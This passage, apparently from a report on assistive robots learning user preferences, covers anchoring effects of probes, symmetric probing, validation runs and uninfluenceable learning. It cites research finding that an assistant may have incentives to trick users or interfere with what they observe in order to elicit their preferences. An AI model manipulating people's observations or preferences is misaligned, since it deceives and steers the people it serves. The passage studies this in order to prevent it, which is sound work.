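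A planner can also value information only for how it serves the person's objective, as Hu and Fisac's does in simulated traffic. Such a planner gets no reward for involvement or low uncertainty as such, but it can still have reasons to trick the person. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) analyses an assistant that serves the person's own preferences. If the person picks whatever looks best at the moment, the assistant may do best by interfering with what they can observe, to query their preferences. That incentive disappears if the person plays optimally or can communicate their preferences. A robot arm therefore has less reason to manoeuvre its user into revealing their preferences if they can state them directly.

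Another idea is to probe equally far on both sides of the current estimate. In the anchoring example, a probe at 0.8 makes the person want 0.5 and one at 0.2 makes them want 0.26. The average is 0.38, which is what they would want after seeing the estimate of 0.5. Symmetric probes therefore cancel the shift that they add, but not the pull of the estimate. They also work less well if shifts last. A probe at 0.8 followed by one at 0.2 then leaves the person wanting 0.38, while the opposite order leaves them wanting about 0.48, so the robot would have to vary the order. Sometimes the robot can't probe on one side, for instance when the cup is already close to the table. The only support for this remedy so far is arithmetic, and apparently no experiment has tested it.

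The robot can also check what it has learned on runs without probes. If it has settled on 0.3, it carries the cup at 0.3 for a while and sees whether the person still pushes. Bestick and colleagues similarly used 16 further handovers to test what each of their robots had learned. For cars, Feng recommends randomised comparisons in simulators and a record of how the system chose each intervention, including the times it gave no prompt. Otherwise a prompt can look useful only because the car gave it in easy situations.

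Such a check can reveal a misreading but not a lasting change of mind, because someone who has come to like 0.5 will leave an arm at 0.5 alone. To detect a lasting change, the robot needs evidence from before its first probe, such as a run in which the person carried the cup themselves. Armstrong and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which the learner pursues the objective it would have learned under a fixed default policy. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, and it prevented the pathological behaviour in their grid. An arm would have to estimate what its user would have wanted without the probes, which is much harder than in a grid with two parents. If the early run and the later pushes disagree, the robot can't tell from motion alone whether it changed the person's mind or they changed it themselves, so it would have to ask.
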